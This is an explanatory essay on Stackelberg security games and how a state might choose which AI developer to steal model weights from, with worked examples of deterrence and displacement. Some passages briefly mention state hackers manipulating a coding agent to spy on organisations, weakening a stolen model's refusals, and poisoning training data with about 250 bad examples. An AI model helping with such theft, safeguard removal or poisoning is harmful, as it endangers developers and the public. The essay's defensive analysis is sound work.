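# Stackelberg security games and a state attacker's choice among AI developers

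## What is a Stackelberg security game, and why apply one to the theft of AI models?

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model in which a defender commits to its protection first, and an attacker observes that protection and then chooses the target that suits it best. Since 2007 American security agencies have used such games to schedule police checkpoints, air marshals and harbour patrols. The game also fits a newer problem, the theft of AI models by states, because several companies train frontier models (the most capable of their time) and a state that wants to steal one can choose which developer to attack.

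Suppose one developer hardens, meaning it spends on security that makes an attack less likely to succeed or more expensive. The state may then give up the attack because no target is worth the cost, which is deterrence, or move it to another developer, which is displacement. A government that pays one developer to harden gets good value under deterrence but perhaps very little under displacement, because the public may be about as much at risk as before.

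### What there is to steal

A trained AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. Nobody can work out the weights from a description of the model, but anyone who copies them can run the model with suitable chips and software. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The developer still has the original after a copy is stolen, so nothing goes missing that would reveal the theft.

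A state that obtains the weights avoids the expense of training, including the failed experiments. It can use the model without the developer seeing what it asks, and with further training it can weaken the model's refusals to help with, say, a cyberattack. It can also study the model for flaws, which is useful if a rival's companies and ministries rely on the same model. But an operation, meaning one sustained attempt to steal from one developer, ties up skilled people and risks exposure. Even a well-funded intelligence service therefore has a reason to compare what each developer offers for the effort, and a game-theoretic model starts from that comparison.

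### Leaders, followers and the value of committing first

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Each player has a set of possible actions, or pure strategies, and receives a payoff that depends on both players' choices. A player can also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities, such as action *a* 60% of the time and action *b* the other 40%. The payoff of a mixed strategy is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff against the opponent's strategy. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when each is playing a best response to the other, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

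In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it before choosing. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) gives a small example in which committing first helps the leader. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays *c* | Follower plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays *a*** | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Leader plays *b*** | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

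If both players move at once, the leader plays *a*, because *a* earns one point more than *b* whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to *a* is *c*, and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to *b*, visibly and irrevocably, the follower switches to *d*, and the leader gets 4. Committing to a coin toss between the rows is better still. The follower then expects 0.5 from *c* and 1 from *d*, so it plays *d*, and the leader averages 4.5.

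The following calculation extends An and colleagues' example. If the leader plays *a* with probability *q*, the follower expects *q* from *c* and 2(1 − *q*) from *d*, so it prefers *d* when *q* is below two thirds. The leader earns 4 + *q* when the follower plays *d*, so it wants *q* as high as possible while the follower still plays *d*. At exactly two thirds, the follower expects the same payoff from either column, but the leader averages about 4.67 if the follower picks *d* and about 2.67 if it picks *c*.

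So a theory of these games needs a rule for ties. The usual solution concept, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, includes one. As Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, define it, three conditions must hold:

1. The leader's strategy is the best available to it, given how the follower will respond.
2. The follower plays a best response to every strategy the leader might commit to, including the ones it does not choose.
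3. Where several responses are equally good for the follower, it picks the one that is best for the leader.

The third condition has a technical purpose, which is to ensure that the leader has a best strategy. In the example, if ties went against the leader, it could play *a* with probability 0.66, or 0.666, or 0.6666, doing slightly better each time, and no best strategy would exist. With the tie-breaking rule, the best strategy is to play *a* with probability exactly two thirds. The rule looks odd in a theory about terrorists or spies, who do the defender no favours, but it makes the model very little less realistic. A leader who distrusts the follower can play *a* with probability slightly below two thirds and get nearly the same payoff, because the follower then strictly prefers *d*. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport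 Police*, add that a strong Stackelberg equilibrium exists in every game, while a weak one, in which ties go against the leader, may not.

### From a table to a set of targets

In a security game the leader is a defender with too few guards for its targets, and the follower is an attacker who picks one target. Coverage, *c*, is the probability that a target has protection at the moment of the attack. The attacker receives a reward if it finds the target unprotected and a penalty, usually a negative number, if it does not. Its expected payoff from that target is therefore

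(1 − *c*) × reward + *c* × penalty.

The defender also has two payoffs for each target, depending on whether the target is protected when attacked, and averages them in the same way. Jain and colleagues give the example of a target that is worth 30 to the attacker if unprotected and −10 if protected, while the defender gets −20 and 5. At coverage *c*, the attacker expects 30 − 40*c*, which reaches zero when coverage is three quarters. Above that level, an attacker that can choose not to attack will stay away, so the defender can deter it without guarding the target all the time.

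One player's gain need not equal the other's loss. An attacker may value the publicity from even a failed attack, and a defender may lose far more than the attacker gains. The standard model assumes that payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and how it is protected. If a bomber strikes terminal 1, the payoffs are the same whether the spare patrol was at terminal 2 or terminal 3. The model also assumes that extra coverage of the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

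### One guard, two targets

A made-up example, small enough to solve by hand, shows what the defender should do. The defender has two targets, A and B, and one guard, who spends a share *c* of the time at A and the rest at B. The attacker gains 10 from attacking A unguarded and 5 from attacking B unguarded, but loses 5 if the guard is there. The defender loses 20 from an unguarded attack on A, 5 from one on B, and nothing if the guard is there.

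The attacker's expected payoff at A is 10(1 − *c*) − 5*c*, or 10 − 15*c*. At B, where coverage is 1 − *c*, it is 5*c* − 5(1 − *c*), or 10*c* − 5. The two are equal when 15 = 25*c*, so *c* = 0.6. The table compares that split with three others that a security manager might try.

| Guard's time at A / B | Attacker expects at A | Attacker expects at B | Attacker chooses | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
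| 100% / 0% | −5 | 5 | B | −5 |
| 50% / 50% | 2.5 | 0 | A | −10 |
| 67% / 33% | 0 | 1.67 | B | −3.33 |
| 60% / 40% | 1 | 1 | B (tie) | −3 |

The even split fails because the attacker goes for the more valuable target, A. Splitting the guard's time in proportion to value, two to one, is more sensible but still not right. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues point out in *IRIS* that value-weighted schedules in general don't account for how the attacker changes its plan after seeing the schedule. In this case, the two-to-one split over-protects A, so the attacker moves to B.

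At 60/40 the two targets are equally attractive to the attacker, which is why no other split does better for the defender. If A were more attractive, the attacker would go there, and the defender would gain by moving time to A from B, which nobody was going to attack. If B were more attractive, the defender would gain by moving time to B. At 60/40, the tie-breaking rule sends the attacker to B, where the defender loses 3 on average, instead of 8 at A. A defender who would rather not rely on the rule can choose 61/39. The attacker then strictly prefers B, and the defender's expected loss rises only to 3.05.

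The same logic applies with more targets. The defender adds coverage to the most attractive target until it is only as attractive as the next, then adds coverage to both, and so on until the guards run out. A target gets no coverage if, even unguarded, it is less attractive than the guarded ones. Protecting one target can also displace the attack to another. If A had a perfect alarm and B stayed at 40% coverage, the attacker would go to B and still expect a payoff of 1.

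This assumes that the attacker can see the probabilities behind the guard's schedule. Korzhyk and colleagues examined what happens if it cannot, so that both sides in effect move at once. They proved that in a large class of security games the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender need not know whether the attacker is watching. In the example's Nash equilibrium, the attacker strikes A one time in five and B four times in five, which makes the guard equally useful at either place, and the defender's schedule is still 60/40. The defender loses 4 on average, somewhat more than when the attacker can see the probabilities, but would not gain by changing the schedule. The result has a limit that matters for states, because Korzhyk and colleagues found that when the attacker can strike several targets at once, the defender's Stackelberg strategy is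 not a Nash equilibrium strategy in a relatively large number of games.

### From duopoly to airports

Stackelberg games are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934) described a market in which one firm sets its output first and a second firm reacts. In the textbook version, where the firms have equal costs and the price falls in a straight line as output rises, the leader produces twice as much as the follower and earns twice the profit. The leader has this advantage only because it cannot change its output later. If it could, it would produce less once the follower had responded, and a follower who expected that would produce more from the start.

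In von Stackelberg's model, firms chose a definite quantity. *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006), by the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, considers a leader who commits to a mixed strategy instead. For each of the follower's actions, their two-player method finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that action a best response. It then compares these mixtures and picks the one that is best for the leader. This method solves the two-target example, where the defender loses 8 under the best schedule that draws the attack to A and 3 under the best schedule that draws it to B. The calculation is quick if the leader knows what the follower wants. It becomes hard, in the technical sense that no efficient general method is likely to exist, when the leader faces several possible types of follower with different aims.

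In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), the political scientist Robert Powell modelled a government that divides a fixed budget among sites before a terrorist group chooses where to strike. The government does best by minimising the attacker's highest available payoff, which again evens out the payoffs across targets. Powell also considered spending on border defence or intelligence, which protects many sites at once. Such spending gives the attacker no particular reason to prefer one site to another. The same distinction between protecting one site and protecting all of them applies to AI developers.

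### What the deployed systems showed

The airport police in Los Angeles were the first to put such a game to daily use. Their system, ARMOR, has chosen which inbound roads get a vehicle checkpoint since August 2007 and which terminals get a dog patrol since November 2007. Officers had previously opened a checkpoint one day and closed it the next, a pattern an observer could have learned in a week. Pita, Jain and colleagues evaluated the system in three ways in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. First, they compared the police's expected payoff in the model with that of a schedule that treats all locations alike. With one checkpoint and a particular mix of adversaries, ARMOR scored −1.72 against −2.11 for the uniform schedule, and three dog teams under ARMOR outscored six teams sent out uniformly at random. Second, they found that the checkpoints in use varied from week to week as intended. Third,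 they asked the police, who said they were pleased with the system.

The payoff comparison does not test whether the model is right. ARMOR picks the schedule with the highest payoff in the model, and uniform randomising is one of the schedules it could have picked, so ARMOR cannot score lower than uniform randomising there. The figures do show how much the choice of schedule matters if the model is right, and the result for the dog teams is striking. Police arrested people carrying weapons at ARMOR's checkpoints, but Pita and colleagues cautioned that this was "not a controlled experiment". *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a later account from the same research programme, adds that seizures of firearms and drugs rose significantly after the deployment and that the police kept the system for ten years. Both facts are encouraging, though a smuggler carrying a gun in a car is probably not the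 patient, observant attacker that the theory assumes.

IRIS does a similar job for the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover officers on commercial flights. Experts could enter four payoffs for each of about ten targets at the airport, but not for each of tens of thousands of daily flights. Tsai and colleagues therefore had the software calculate each flight's risk from attributes such as passenger numbers and route. The schedules also had to bring each marshal back and allow for travel time, since a marshal cannot leave New York at 10:00 and London at 10:30. To make the game solvable, the researchers tracked only each target's coverage instead of listing every possible assignment of guards. With three guards and ten sites, this reduces 120 actions to 10. The Air Marshal Service began limited use in October 2009 after an internal review. Tests of this kind can show that the software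 produces workable schedules fast enough and that they score better in the model than cruder ones, but not how many hijackings the schedules prevent. The model also assumes that attackers observe the coverage, which is somewhat awkward because the officers work undercover.

The Coast Guard went further in testing PROTECT, which has scheduled boat patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011. The system decides when a patrol starts, which areas it visits and what the crew does in each. Its designers assumed that attackers make mistakes, more often when a mistake does them little harm, rather than calculating perfectly. An and colleagues published patrol records from before and after the change. Earlier patrols had peaked on one day of the week and almost stopped on another, and the more valuable areas had not consistently received more visits. Under PROTECT, the gap between days disappeared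 and the valuable areas were visited more consistently. A team of mock attackers, asked by the Coast Guard to think like al-Qaeda, judged that deterrence had improved. Boat crews also began to file reports of illicit activity, where none had been documented before.

This is the best evidence of the three, but it is still indirect. The patrol records show that the crews' behaviour changed, which matters because the schedules can only help if crews follow them. The other findings are harder to attribute to the schedules, because the crews received better guidance on how to patrol at the same time, and An and colleagues credit the two jointly. The mock attackers were also assessing a system that their own advice had helped to shape.

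Even the most careful evaluation would have been limited, because serious attacks on airports and harbours are very rare and an attacker who gives up seldom tells anyone. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, concede that the tests computer scientists normally run, such as proofs that a schedule is optimal, "may be largely irrelevant" to whether the schedule works. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) likewise calls the evaluation of these systems potentially "quite limited", and points to a later project on the Los Angeles Metro, where researchers could run a large field trial. One of that project's targets was fare evasion, which happens every day. More recently, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, credit security games with saving the US government over $100 million.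 That may well be true, but money saved on patrols doesn't measure attacks prevented, and Milind Tambe, one of the paper's four authors, led the work on these systems.

### Why the model suits theft from AI developers

Jain and colleagues name four features that make a problem suitable for a Stackelberg game: intelligent players, defences that others can observe, targets of unequal value, and too few resources to protect everything. Theft from AI developers clearly has at least three of them. A state's intelligence service plans its attacks, the models differ in value, and no developer can close every route in through its staff, suppliers and computers. It is less clear how much an outsider can learn about a developer's defences. Kim and colleagues, who apply the game to auditing AI training data and models rather than to theft, defend the assumption that attackers can observe defences as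 a cautious one. A policy that works against an attacker who has seen part of it will probably also work against one who has seen less.

The airport model needs some changes to fit AI developers. Airport guards move between terminals, and much of the protection comes from randomizing their schedule. A developer's security measures, such as strict limits on who can access the weights, mostly stay fixed, so "coverage" has to mean the ongoing chance that an operation against that developer fails. Each developer also pays for only its own protection, whereas one police force protects all the terminals. Finally, the standard game gives the attacker one strike, but a state may have enough people to run several operations at once. In that case, when one developer improves its security, it does not necessarily divert an attack to another, because the state may already have been attacking them all.

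## How is a state's choice among AI developers written as a game?

The game has one attacker, a state, and several developers, each of which protects only its own models. Two numbers describe developer *i*. Its success probability, *pᵢ*, is the chance that one operation against it ends in theft. Its valuation, *vᵢ*, is what a successful theft from it is worth to the state. Events follow in this order:

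1. Each developer chooses its security, which fixes *pᵢ*.
2. The state observes the success probabilities of all the developers.
3. The state chooses which developers to attack. It wants the largest possible sum of *pᵢ* × *vᵢ*, and its budget limits how many operations it can run.
4. Each operation succeeds or fails. The state gains *vᵢ* from a success and nothing from a failure.

The state's expected gain from attacking developer *i* is *pᵢ* × *vᵢ*. This is the airport formula, (1 − *c*) × reward + *c* × penalty, with a success probability *pᵢ* = 1 − *c*, a reward of *vᵢ* and a penalty of zero. The zero penalty is a simplification, since a failed operation may expose the state's agents or methods.

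If every operation uses the same share of the budget, the state's problem is easy to solve. The state ranks the developers by expected take and attacks from the top down until the budget runs out. Replacing any developer it attacks with a lower-ranked one would reduce the total expected take.

In this basic version the state always attacks, because even a well-protected developer offers an expected gain above zero. The state can be deterred only if attacking has a cost. If an operation costs *k*, in the same units as the valuations, the state attacks developer *i* only when *pᵢ* × *vᵢ* is greater than *k*. The developer can therefore deter an attack by reducing the attack's probability of success below *k* ÷ *vᵢ*. For a developer whose model is worth twice as much, this threshold is half as high. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) uses a similar payoff. Its attacker decides separately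 for each defended player whether to attack, and maximises the total damage minus the cost of the attacks.

Korzhyk and colleagues note that in a Stackelberg game the attacker needs to know the defence but not the defender's payoffs, while the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs. So the state can ignore how badly a theft would hurt a developer. To predict the state's choice, a developer has to estimate how much its own model and its rivals' models are worth to the state, and how good its rivals' security is.

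### An example with three developers

Developers A, B and C will serve as the running example. Their numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, and describe no real companies.

| Developer | Valuation | Success probability | Expected take |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| B | 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| C | 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| A after hardening | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A has the most valuable model and the best security, while C has the least valuable model and the worst security. C is the easiest developer to steal from but initially the least attractive target. A then spends enough on security to cut the state's chance of stealing its model from 0.3 to 0.1. B and C leave their security unchanged, and the state sees A's change before it chooses a target.

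Before A hardens, a state that can run one operation attacks A, and a state that can run two operations attacks A and B. This depends on every operation using the same amount of the budget, which the example assumes unless the text says otherwise. Suppose instead that the state has two teams, and that A is so well protected that an operation against it needs both, while B and C need one each. The state would then attack B and C, for a total expected take of 4.5, and leave A alone even though A has the highest expected take of the three.

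It also allows only one operation per developer. Korzhyk and colleagues make much the same assumption, since their model counts several attacks on one target as a single attack. A real state could try again. If a second attempt on A had an independent 30% chance of success, it would matter only when the first had failed, so it would add 0.7 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.1 to the expected take, the same as a first operation against C. In practice the second attempt would probably do worse, because a developer that notices the first is likely to tighten its security.

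Giving each developer a single success probability is also a simplification, because the probability depends on who is attacking and how hard they try. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, distinguish five levels of attacker capacity. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of spending on AI for cyberattack and defence, the chance of a breach depends on both sides' investment, and more investment by the defender can raise the return on the attacker's. In the A, B, C example, by contrast, hardening lowers the success probability permanently, and the state doesn't respond by putting more effort into each operation.

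### Four differences from the airport

The first difference is that every target has its own defender. Nobody can move security staff from one AI company to another, so nobody can even out the attacker's payoffs across targets, as the single guard did. Each developer's best choice also depends on what the others do. Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Multidefender Security Games*, start from a model with one target per defender. They point out that an attacker's limited resources link otherwise unconnected defenders. A state with one team can't attack both A and B, so B's risk depends on A's security even if the two companies share no staff, suppliers or software.

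The usual rule that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour also fails with separate defenders, because it doesn't specify which defender to favour. Lou and colleagues give an example with two defenders who each value their own target at 1 and leave it unprotected. Each assumes that the attacker will break the tie by attacking the other, so neither sees a reason to spend anything on protection. One of them must be wrong, because the attacker will certainly attack one of the targets. Lou and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose at random among equally good targets. The problem doesn't arise with A, B and C because their expected takes all differ.

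The defenders may also have no equilibrium, or stable set of choices. Lou and colleagues show that this can happen even when the defenders can randomise. Song, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, find the same under fairly restrictive conditions when each defender assigns patrol-like schedules that cover several targets. We can still analyse what happens when A hardens and the others change nothing, because only the state then has a decision to make.

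The second difference from the airport is that theft copies a model without destroying it, so the thief's gain doesn't equal the owner's loss. *Certified Safe* (2024) puts the training bill that a thief avoids at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer doesn't lose that sum, because it can still run and sell the model, but it loses some of its lead and perhaps some customers. The model also remains a target for other states, and even for the same one after an update. A thief can also take a model that the developer has trained but not yet put to use.

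Copying also affects how to set the valuation. A state that already has A's current model gains little from stealing it again, so *vᵢ* depends on what the state holds. The valuation should also subtract the cost of using the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training costs level off while the computation needed to run a model grows a hundredfold. A state that wanted to use a stolen model as widely as today's leading models are used would then spend far more on running it than it had saved on training. A state short of chips might reasonably give such a model a low valuation.

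The example gives each developer one target, its weights. Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, are also worth stealing, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine their theft. These insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an outsider can pick some of them up from a short conversation. A fuller game would give each developer two targets, weights and insights, with separate valuations and success probabilities.

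The third difference is that a state can run several attacks at once. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a case, made public by the AI developer Anthropic in November 2025, in which state-backed hackers manipulated the company's coding agent and used it to spy on about thirty organisations. Stealing a heavily guarded model is probably much harder than most of those intrusions. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is meant to protect against operations by the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. So a state that can attack thirty ordinary organisations may still have to choose among developers.

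Korzhyk and colleagues show with a small example why the number of attacks matters to a defender. There are two targets and one guard.

| | Attacker's payoff, guarded / unguarded | Defender's payoff, guarded / unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 2 / 3 | 0 / −1 |
| **Target 2** | 0 / 1 | 0 / −2 |

An attacker with one attack always chooses target 1, which is worth 2 to the attacker even when guarded, while target 2 is never worth more than 1. The defender therefore guards target 1. An attacker with two attacks strikes both targets, and the guard is then more useful at target 2, where it reduces the defender's loss by 2 instead of 1. A change in the attacker's budget alone can therefore change the best place for protection, and the same may be true of the best place for a government's security subsidy.

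With several operations, the state's expected payoff is the sum of the expected takes from each. This holds even if the operations tend to succeed or fail together, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The sum also assumes that the values of the stolen models add up, which is harder to justify. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, observe that existing security games typically either assumed this or allowed the attacker only one target. Under this assumption, thefts from all three developers in the example would be worth 10 + 6 + 3 = 19, but a state that has A's model may have little use for C's.

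The fourth difference concerns who suffers the loss. Airport police exist to protect the people an attack would hurt, whereas a company has to think first of its owners and customers. Yet an attacker with the weights could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it on a large scale, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the risks of stolen weights to those of public weights, except that the usual mitigations may be missing. The game therefore needs another number, *hᵢ*, for the harm to society from a theft from developer *i*, which may differ from both the state's gain and the developer's own loss.

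### Three measures of total theft

Total theft can mean three things, and each adds up something different over the developers that the state attacks.

- The **expected number of thefts** is the sum of the success probabilities, *pᵢ*.
- The **attacker's take** is the sum of *pᵢ* × *vᵢ*. Only this measure guides the state's choice.
- The **harm to society** is the sum of *pᵢ* × *hᵢ*.

If the state attacks all three developers before A hardens, the expected number of thefts is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.4, and the state's take is 3.0 + 2.4 + 2.1 = 7.5. The two measures can rank the same operations differently. An operation against C produces more thefts on average than one against A (0.7 compared with 0.3), but a smaller take (2.1 compared with 3.0).

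Harm is the measure a government should care about most, and it is also the hardest to quantify. If every theft did equal harm, total harm would depend only on the number of thefts. If harm were proportional to the state's valuation, it would be proportional to the attacker's take. Probably neither assumption holds. C's model might be worth little to a state that has trained one nearly as good, yet do serious damage if that state passed it on to criminals. The example therefore doesn't fix the harm figures, and anyone drawing a conclusion about harm has to state which assumption they used.

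### What researchers have published on such games for AI

Literature searches in October 2026 found no paper that solves the game in which a state chooses among several AI developers. The conclusions about A, B and C therefore rest on general results on security games and on arithmetic from the example. Related work addresses different questions. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) concerns the release of AI models and includes a multi-round contest between a defender and an adversary over software vulnerabilities. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. These exercises give some evidence of what informed people expect states to do, but they have no equilibrium to calculate.

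Kim and colleagues come closest in vocabulary, since they apply Stackelberg security games by name to AI safety. They propose three games:

- In the first, an attacker corrupts some of the data or human feedback used in training, and the defender decides what to recheck. Around 250 bad examples can be enough to compromise a model, even a large one, so spot checks may easily miss them. The attacker corrupts the data before the audit takes place, but the defender can still commit to an audit policy beforehand.
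- In the second, an auditing organisation spreads a limited number of reviewers across fields such as coding, medicine and law. The opponent may be a real attacker, or simply stand for not knowing where a model will fail.
- In the third, a company with several models of differing cost and reliability decides which model handles which task.

Their paper appeared in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a conference on multi-agent systems, and it solves none of the three games. Each game has one defender who controls all the protection, as at the airport. Kim and colleagues say that estimating payoffs is a main obstacle to using the games on real systems, and it is also hard to estimate what a state would gain from a stolen model.

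Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, do solve a game. One defender and one attacker race to find the same flaw in an AI system. The defender buys discovery, which finds flaws before the attacker does, at rate *m*. It also buys repair, which ends a successful attack, at rate *μ*. The attacker sees both rates and chooses how much effort, *a*, to put into the search. With effort measured in suitable units, the attacker wins the race with probability *a* ÷ (*a* + *m*) and then benefits for 1 ÷ *μ* units of time on average. If the benefit is *b* per unit of time and each unit of effort costs *s*, the attacker's expected payoff is

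(*b* ÷ *μ*) × *a* ÷ (*a* + *m*) − *s* × *a*.

The first bit of effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of 1 ÷ *m*, so it brings in *b* ÷ (*m* × *μ*) per unit. Further effort brings in less. If the first bit isn't worth its cost, then, no amount of effort is, and the attacker gives up when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *b* ÷ *s*.

In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical example, which they did not fit to real attacks, *b* is 4 and *s* is 1, so the product of the two rates has to reach 4 to deter the attacker. Both rates start at 1, and at those rates the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling both rates or quadrupling either one would be enough to deter it.

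Deterrence may still cost more than it is worth. The defender in the example loses 8 per unit of time while an attack lasts, so at the starting rates it expects to lose 4. If it can buy only discovery, it needs three more units to deter the attacker, and at a price of 1 per unit it should buy them all. At 1.2 per unit, by Majumdar and Chavan's formula, the defender does better to stop at a discovery rate of about 2.78, where its spending and remaining expected loss total about 3.47. Full deterrence would cost 3.6, which is less than the original expected loss of 4, but the last units of discovery would cost more than the losses they prevent. If the defender can also buy repair, deterrence is the best choice when either discovery or repair is cheap enough, which in the example means a price of at most 1 for discovery or at most 0.25 for repair.

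The game has only one defender, so it cannot show displacement, in which a deterred attacker moves to another target. It also assumes that the attacker's benefit ends when the defender repairs the flaw. That is reasonable for someone who has hijacked an AI assistant, but a state that has copied the weights keeps them after the repair. If the benefit is a lasting gain, *V*, the same reasoning gives the deterrence condition *m* ≥ *V* ÷ *s*, which does not depend on the repair rate. A faster response to incidents would then help to deter theft only if it stopped the copying before the thief had the whole model.

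## What happens to total theft when one developer hardens?

If a state can run only one operation, hardening by one developer never raises the state's best payoff, but it can raise the number of thefts. This assumes that the other developers leave their security unchanged, and that the state sees the hardening and values every model as before.

### Five identical developers

Suppose five developers have models worth the same to the state, and each has coverage of 0.5, so an operation against any of them succeeds half the time. The state has no reason to prefer one, so it picks one at random. Each developer therefore has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 chance of losing its model, and the expected number of thefts is 5 × 0.10 = 0.5.

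One developer now raises its coverage slightly, say to 0.55. The state does better by attacking one of the other four, so it picks among them at random. Each of those four now has a 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 chance of losing its model, and the expected number of thefts is still 0.5. The hardened developer's risk has fallen from 0.10 to zero, while the risk to each of the others has risen by 0.025. Lou and colleagues describe this shift of attacks onto other people's assets as a negative externality of security.

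Suppose the developers harden one after another, each to coverage of 0.7. After two have hardened, the other three each face a risk of about 0.17. After four have hardened, the last developer faces the whole 0.5. Total theft stays at 0.5 until the fifth developer hardens, when it falls to 0.3. That last step raises the risk to each of the first four from zero to 0.06, because the state no longer has a reason to avoid them.

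These results depend on the state seeing who has hardened. If one developer secretly cuts the state's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1, the state still picks at random among all five, and the expected number of thefts falls to (4 × 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.42. The hardened developer's risk falls to 0.02, and the risk to each of the others stays at 0.10. So the developer gains slightly less from secret hardening than from visible hardening, but total theft falls by 16% instead of staying the same.

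### Developers A, B and C

In the running example, the state's expected take from attacking A falls from 3.0 to 1.0 when A hardens, so the state attacks B instead. The expected number of thefts rises from 0.3 to 0.4 because B's security is weaker than A's was before hardening. The state's expected take falls from 3.0 to 2.4 because B's model is worth less.

The result depends on how much A improves. The state is indifferent between A and B when its chance of success against A is 0.24, since 0.24 × 10 = 2.4. The table shows the outcomes on either side of that point.

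| Chance of success against A | State attacks | Expected thefts | State's expected take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | A | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | A | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.23 | B | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 0.10 | B | 0.40 | 2.4 |

A modest improvement in A's security lowers both measures, because the state keeps attacking A and fails more often. A slightly larger improvement makes the state switch to B, and the number of thefts jumps. A has a strong incentive to go that far, since its own risk then drops from about 0.24 to zero. A government that cared only about the number of thefts would want A to stop just short of that point, though no government could estimate the probabilities well enough to aim for it. Once the state has switched, further spending by A changes nothing unless B hardens too, the state misjudges its chances, or another attacker with different preferences appears.

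If B or C had hardened instead of A, total theft would not have changed, because the state wasn't going to attack either of them. But if B hardens after A and cuts the state's chance of success there below 0.35, the state moves on to C. The expected number of thefts is then 0.7, more than twice the original figure, while the state's expected take is 2.1, 30% below the original.

So far the state has always attacked someone, but if each operation has a cost, hardening A can deter it from attacking anyone. Suppose an operation costs 2.5. Before A hardens, the state gains a net 0.5 by attacking A. Afterwards its best remaining target is B, but attacking B would lose it a net 0.1, so it attacks no one and total theft falls to zero. This happens only if an operation costs between 2.4 and 3.0. At a lower cost the state attacks B instead, and at a higher cost it would not have attacked A in the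 first place.

### Why the state's best payoff cannot rise

In each of these cases the state ended up no better off. The same is true for any number of developers, whether the state can run one operation or several.

A plan is any set of operations that the state can afford, including doing nothing, which has a payoff of zero. If an operation against developer *i* costs *kᵢ*, a plan's payoff is the sum of *pᵢ* × *vᵢ* − *kᵢ* over the developers it targets. Suppose developer *j* now hardens.

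1. Hardening lowers *pⱼ* or raises *kⱼ*, so every plan that includes *j* pays less than before.
2. Every plan that leaves out *j* pays exactly what it did before.
3. No plan has therefore become more attractive. Whichever plan is best now was also available before, with a payoff at least as high, and the state's best plan at that time paid at least as much again.

In symbols, let *U* be the payoff of a plan before hardening and *U*′ its payoff afterwards. If *S* was the best plan before and *T* is the best plan now, then

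*U*′(*T*) ≤ *U*(*T*) ≤ *U*(*S*).

Hardening may also make an operation against *j* use more of the state's budget. Some plans then exceed that budget, and the state cannot gain from having fewer plans to choose from.

The proof also implies a limit on how much one developer can achieve. Even if *j* has perfect security, the state can use its best plan that leaves out *j*. In the running example, A's hardening can therefore reduce the state's payoff by at most 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6, however much A spends. If B's model were nearly as attractive a target as A's, this limit would be close to zero.

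The proof doesn't cover the number of thefts, which the state isn't trying to maximise. It also requires the valuations to stay fixed, and they might not if, for example, strong security convinced the state that A had something special to hide.

There is also an exception for the state's gross take, before the cost of the operations. An example involves two other developers, D and E.

| | Gross take | Cost of operation | Net payoff |
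|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| **E** | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| **D after hardening** | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The state at first attacks D, which has less to steal than E but costs much less to attack. When D hardens, the state moves to E. Its net payoff falls from 2.0 to 1.5, as the proof requires, but its gross take rises from 3.0 to 3.5 because D's low attack cost had been drawing it away from a more valuable theft. If harm to society follows the value of the stolen models, hardening D has made society worse off, even though the state's costs also rose. This cannot happen when the state runs a single operation and every target costs the same to attack, because gross take and net payoff then differ by a constant.

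### Shavell's model of precautions against theft

Economists met the same problem in their work on burglary. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, asked whether households that protect themselves separately spend too much or too little. His model separates three effects of precautions:

- **Diversion**, his word for displacement. Iron bars on one house may send a thief to another.
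- **Theft reduction.** A thief who enters a well-protected house gets away with less.
- **Deterrence.** When all houses have better protection, burglary pays less and thieves do less of it.

A household acting alone can divert burglars to other houses, but only if its precautions are visible. A safe inside the house diverts nobody, although it still reduces what a burglar can take. The household also ignores deterrence, because thieves respond to the precautions of the whole population, and one house among thousands has almost no effect on their behavior.

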